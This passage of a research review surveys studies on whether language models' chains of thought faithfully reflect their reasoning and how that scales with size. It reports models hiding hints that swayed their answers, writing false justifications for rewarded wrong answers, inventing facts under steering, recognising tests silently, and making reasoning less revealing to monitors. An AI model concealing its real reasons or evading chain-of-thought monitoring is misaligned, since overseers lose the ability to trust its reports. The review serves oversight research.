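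Xin tried to remove this effect by counting only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. That raised Qwen3 0.6B from 18% to 44%. Among the twelve models with at least 50% step accuracy, reliance still increased with size (a rank correlation of 0.80). Xin concluded that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when it gets them right. Another explanation is possible, because a model can get the opening steps right and still make a mistake later, and the capable models that failed to follow an edit mostly ended in a different wrong arrangement. The clearer result is that models rarely reached the right answer despite the false line. They returned to the true sequence at most 6% of the time, and Qwen3 14B almost never did.

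### Needing the text and using it

Xin's result fits the 2023 one if a model's reliance on written reasoning depends on how hard it finds the task. ARC Easy left little room for written reasoning to help the 175B model. In the box puzzle, no capable model beat chance without written steps once there were four or more swaps, so the models had to work out the answer in the text. As models grow, they need the text less on easy tasks but use it more consistently on tasks they can't solve without it.

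The same-answer rate would support a similar conclusion on the long puzzles. With 24 swaps, Qwen3 14B was right almost 100% of the time with written steps and about 4% of the time without them, so its two answers could rarely match.

The two measures disagree on two-swap puzzles. Qwen3 14B solved 58% of these without steps, so its same-answer rate would be at least about that high, and it would look unreliant on the steps for many of them. But it followed the edit on 99.6% of all 1,800 problems. Even if every exception was among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit on at least 97% of those. The model was using the steps on problems it could often solve without them, which the same-answer rate cannot detect.

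Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually, as larger models solve more of these puzzles unaided. The study can't test this because it stops at 14B, where the scores are already near 100%. It also covers only one artificial task, with worked examples that teach the model to derive each line from the one above. Xin switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode and ran the largest models in compressed form, which slightly lowered reliance in the one model tested both ways. The OLMo 2 checkpoints never learned the puzzle well enough to show whether longer training changes reliance. The filler-token studies found that much larger models can already do some multi-step reasoning without writing it down, so the limit of four swaps may not hold for them.

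### Recovery from corrupted steps

Bowman had wanted to see the added-mistakes test on models of every size. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran something close to it on 13 models, using school-level word problems. They gave each model either the start of a correct solution or the same start with an arithmetic error, and had the model finish the solution. The error cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22%, Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 96% to 61%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, Qwen3 235B's fell from 99% to 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. The fitted size trend uses guessed sizes for the closed models, between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, but the open models alone show the same contrast.

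Larger models thus resist errors in this experiment but follow them in Xin's. As Xin points out, the errors differ in how easily the model can check them. A wrong sum in a word problem conflicts with numbers that are still in the question, so the model only has to redo one calculation. The false line in the box puzzle describes a possible arrangement, and the model must replay every swap from the beginning to find the error.

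The added-mistakes test would count these unchanged answers against the larger models, but some of those models had clearly read the text. In one problem, the inserted error turned 40 − 7 into $89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated $33 and reached the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes and also used $33, but did not state which figure was wrong. In another problem, GPT-4o mini was given 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error through to its answer.

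*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined how three models recovered from errors on four datasets. It separated recoveries that the written reasoning supported from those in which the model reached the right answer despite invalid reasoning. Larger errors made recovery easier overall. But changes that increased the supported recoveries consistently reduced the unsupported ones, and vice versa, which a single recovery rate would hide.

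Larger models are not always better at recovering from unhelpful reasoning, either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted passages into the chains of thought of reasoning models from three families. When the passage was the opening of a solution to an unrelated question, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and often worse, because they tended to carry on with the wrong topic. Adding "But wait, let me think again" did not remove the pattern. The models could usually identify such a passage as irrelevant when asked, but often didn't use this ability while reasoning.

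In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models. On school-level mathematics, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's answer 9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 5% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for a group of models with at most 8 billion parameters. These results resemble the 2023 trend, but a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer 91% of the time, while the 685B general model DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that it had not received such training, which weakens their evidence.

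A model can also score low on this test and still need its reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without a chain of thought and 96% with one, yet deleting any single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The remaining sentences were evidently enough for it to recover what was missing.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

All these experiments infer what happens inside a model from its answers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the answer there directly by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. If the probe succeeds early in the chain of thought, the model was already leaning towards its answer by then.

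*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671B) and GPT-OSS (120B). At each point in the chain of thought, it compared the probe's prediction with the result of an early answering test and with the judgement of another language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text-reading model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the predictions of the probe and the text-reading model improved together.

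Boppana and colleagues expressed this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improve over the chain. A value near zero means the text keeps pace with the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched when the written reasoning reached the difference between the versions. The same task can therefore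 contain both kinds of chain. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below 90%.

On MMLU, a probe could read the answer more easily at the start of the chain in larger models, as expected from the 2023 finding. In a 1.5B model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while in the 671B model it was accurate almost at once. The trend was uneven, with 7B, 14B and 32B models giving similar results. The smaller models were also Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, so they differed from the 671B model in more than size.

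An answer that can be read from a model before it reasons might still be only a first guess that plays no part in the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They probed each model for its answer to a yes-or-no question just before it began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes nearly always scored above 0.9 on three of the four tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and the largest model's was the highest.

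When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer during the reasoning, the models often changed their answers, more so than under equally strong pushes in random directions. Some made up facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The early leaning can therefore shape both the answer and the argument for it.

The written reasoning can still affect the answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, and written reasoning improved accuracy in only some of the models. But when Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

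## Tests of whether the stated reasoning is accurate

In the experiments described so far, researchers edit or delete the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In a second kind of test, they change the question instead. If this changes the model's answer, they check whether the explanation reveals that influence. This measures whether the stated reasoning is accurate, not how much the model relies on it, so the results need not follow the 2023 trend.

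### Hints in the question

The best-known version comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, the last two of whom also worked on the 2023 size comparison. They added hints towards a particular answer to the prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their chains of thought did not mention the hint.

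In 2025, Anthropic used this method on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others implied wrongdoing, such as a message that gave the answer after telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

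Two models from different developers can't show a size trend, but the study also examined how reliance relates to disclosure. The researchers had noticed that the models seldom used the unfaithful chains to reach their answers. They suspected that a model trained to use its reasoning more would also disclose more, so they trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems. Disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

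In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. The five kinds of hint written as text produced 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. A second method searched the chain for keywords and passed unclear cases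 to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters active per token (billions) | Hints disclosed, Claude judge (%) | Hints disclosed, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 32 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 75.3 | 96.0 |
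| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 7 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 39.7 | 37.1 |

Young found almost no relation between disclosure and the number of active parameters (R² = 0.07) and concluded that training matters more than size. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the large models in the study, they are a small fraction of the total.

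Measuring size by active rather than total parameters makes a large difference. Among the 11 models of known size in Young's paper, those with more total parameters tended to disclose hints more often. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of total parameters gives an R² of about 0.55 with the Claude judge and 0.49 with the other method (my calculation from Young's figures, not one in the paper). The models come from different developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of training, and two 32B models, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, differ by almost 25 points. But the data do not show that size is irrelevant, and they do not support the idea that larger models disclose less.

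The absolute rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 74.4% with keywords alone, 82.6% with keywords and the panel, and 69.7% with the Claude judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one of the last two methods and seventh under the other, although Young describes the ranking of models as stable across them.

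Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from an illicitly accessed answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A separate keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

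### Inserted words

A disclosure rate covers only the cases in which the hint worked. A model that mentioned every hint, including those that had no effect, would score 100%, even though readers couldn't tell from its explanations which hints mattered. Siegel and colleagues designed their 2025 study to avoid this problem. They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of common-sense and language questions.

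The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, kept only the most natural-sounding 5% of the results, and had the model answer again. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text supports or contradicts a statement. The text was about a teacher warning her students to be quiet, and the statement was that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. The model first called the relation neutral. After the researchers added "exultantly" to describe how the class should enjoy the trip, the model changed its answer to contradiction and mentioned the word in its explanation.

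Another text described an older man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building, and the statement was that the man is outdoors. The model first gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, it gave a 93.8% probability that the text supports the statement. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and didn't mention "greyish", so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that this word had changed the answer.

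An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed an answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input, since the inserted word would always be in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted how often explanations mentioned inserted words that had *not* changed the answer. Their main measure, F-AUROC, combines the two rates. For a single prompt it reduces to:

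score = (1 + *m* − *n*) ÷ 2

Here *m* and *n* are the shares of influential and uninfluential words, respectively, that the explanations mention. A model with *m* = 80% and *n* = 30% scores 0.75. A model that mentions every word has *m* = *n* = 100% and scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. The full measure uses five prompts that ask for explanations of different lengths, so that a model does not lose points merely for being brief or wordy.

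Within each family, larger models scored higher, and every measure rose with accuracy on the original questions. This is the opposite of the 2023 trend, but the two results are compatible because a model can depend less on its written reasoning and still describe its reasons better. The scores also average over prompts that ask for the explanation before the answer and prompts that ask for it afterwards, when it can't have influenced the answer.

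Part of the trend may come from differences in the models' answers rather than from better self-description. A weak model may change its answer for no sensible reason when a word is added, and an ordinary-sounding explanation will then leave the word out. When a strong model changes its answer, the added word is more likely to matter to the meaning, so any sensible explanation would mention it. Siegel and colleagues make the related point that when an accurate model answers common-sense questions like those in their tasks, a convincing explanation and a faithful one are probably the same. The tasks also give models no incentive to hide anything, so they leave out the cases that matter most for oversight.

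### Predicting the answer to a similar case

An explanation can omit an inserted word and still reveal a good deal about how the model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. For example, if a model decides that a patient does not have heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient of another age. The researchers can then check whether the model gives one.

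They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models served as observers. Each predicted the tested model's second answer twice, once knowing only its first answer and once with its explanation as well. The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

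NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanations make the observers less accurate.

Explanations helped the observers for all 18 models, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by another family's model that had given the same first answer. These substitutes helped the observers less, even when a stronger model had written them. The original explanations must therefore have carried some information specific to the model that wrote them. Most of the tests used explanations written for users, but the conclusions were the same when the observers read the chains of thought instead.

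The size trend was mixed. NSG rose steadily through six Qwen 3 models and generally rose in Gemma 3, while the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. The share of explanations after which all five observers predicted wrongly shows a similar pattern:

| Family | Smaller model | All observers wrong (%) | Larger model | All observers wrong (%) |
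|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 15.1 | 32B | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9 | 27B | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 8.4 | GPT-5.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8 | Opus | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8 | Pro | 7.8 |

In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

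*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict how the answer would change without a hint. When a chain fails, the model rewrites it so that it mentions the hint's influence, then trains on the new version. In one case, after training, GPT-OSS-120B argued that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's preferred answer.

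Before this training, larger models were no better at disclosing a hint's influence. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35% on a measure that combines detecting influence when it was real and not reporting it when there was none. After training, the larger model reached 70% and the smaller one 61% on kinds of hint that neither had seen in training, so size did help the models learn to disclose. The training worked poorly for hints *against* an option, where the 235B model's score rose only from 53% to 57%.

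### Editing the input to change the answer

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), had a model classify a text, edit it as little as possible to try to change its own classification, and then classify the edited text. The edit counted as faithful if the label changed, since the model had correctly identified something its decision depended on.

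The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Larger models succeeded far more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size (correlation 0.87).

This is a strong trend, but success may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. A model that replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review will probably change its own classification and that of any other competent reader. Larger models are better at making such edits and at classifying the result, so some of the rise may reflect general skill with language. In one variant of the prompt, the models first had to name the key evidence. Their edits then came closer to human judgements of what mattered but changed the models' own answers less often, so agreement with human judgement can be misleading.

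### Tests that stop working as models improve

Bowman objected that the 2023 measure becomes noisy when a model makes few errors. The hint test has a similar weakness, because it can detect an omission only if the hint changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

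Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 safety report on that model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The best earlier tests had relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed. Anthropic still expected the model's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety, because a review of training data and test transcripts had found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. Such a review can catch reasoning that contradicts the model's later actions, but it would probably miss reasoning that omits a hidden influence, which the hint test was meant to detect.

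In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. But as models become more resistant to hints, the rates at which they disclose a hint's influence are based on fewer and less typical questions. Each model's rate is also based only on the questions where hints changed its own answers, which makes comparisons between model sizes less reliable.

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure to avoid the problem by requiring neither errors nor misleading hints. However, they acknowledge that the result becomes unstable if observers can already predict nearly every answer without the explanation, because the denominator of the NSG is then small. The pairs of cases must therefore be hard enough to predict.

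They also argue that researchers should not count on models' reliance on their explanations to keep those explanations accurate. Existing work suggests that explanations are more faithful when the answer depends on them, but fewer answers will depend on them as models learn to do more reasoning internally. On this view, the 2023 trend is a reason to measure the faithfulness of explanations directly.

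Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 has no separate section on reasoning faithfulness. Its alignment assessment covers the narrower questions of whether the model's reasoning text contains encoded content, which was the concern behind the 2023 paraphrasing test, and how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. In its later report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic warned that reading the chain of thought may no longer be enough to monitor frontier models reliably. An analysis of that model's internal activity had found some reasoning that never appeared in the text, in a small share of training episodes.

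### Monitoring more capable models

A chain of thought is useful for oversight if it lets a reader notice misbehaviour or identify what drove a decision, even if it is not a complete account of the model's reasoning. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations for it across 24 test environments. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that a monitor did better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

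Longer chains were typically easier to monitor in that study. In Anthropic's 2025 result, the chains that omitted a hint were the longer ones. Both findings can hold, because a model that reasons at greater length may reveal more overall and still write at length when justifying an answer that came from a hint. Young found no consistent relation between a model's typical chain length and its disclosure rate.

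*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reported that monitorability tends to fall as models become more capable, and that closed models are generally less monitorable than open ones. This is closer to the 2023 trend than most of the results on explanatory faithfulness are. However, capability is not the same as size, and the closed models differ from the open ones in many other ways. Monitorability was higher when a model had to reason through the decisive factor to produce its response, as the models in Xin's box puzzle had to work out long sequences of swaps in writing. In stress tests, both open and closed models could make their reasoning less revealing, and some of the largest drops in monitorability were on tasks that did not require such reasoning.
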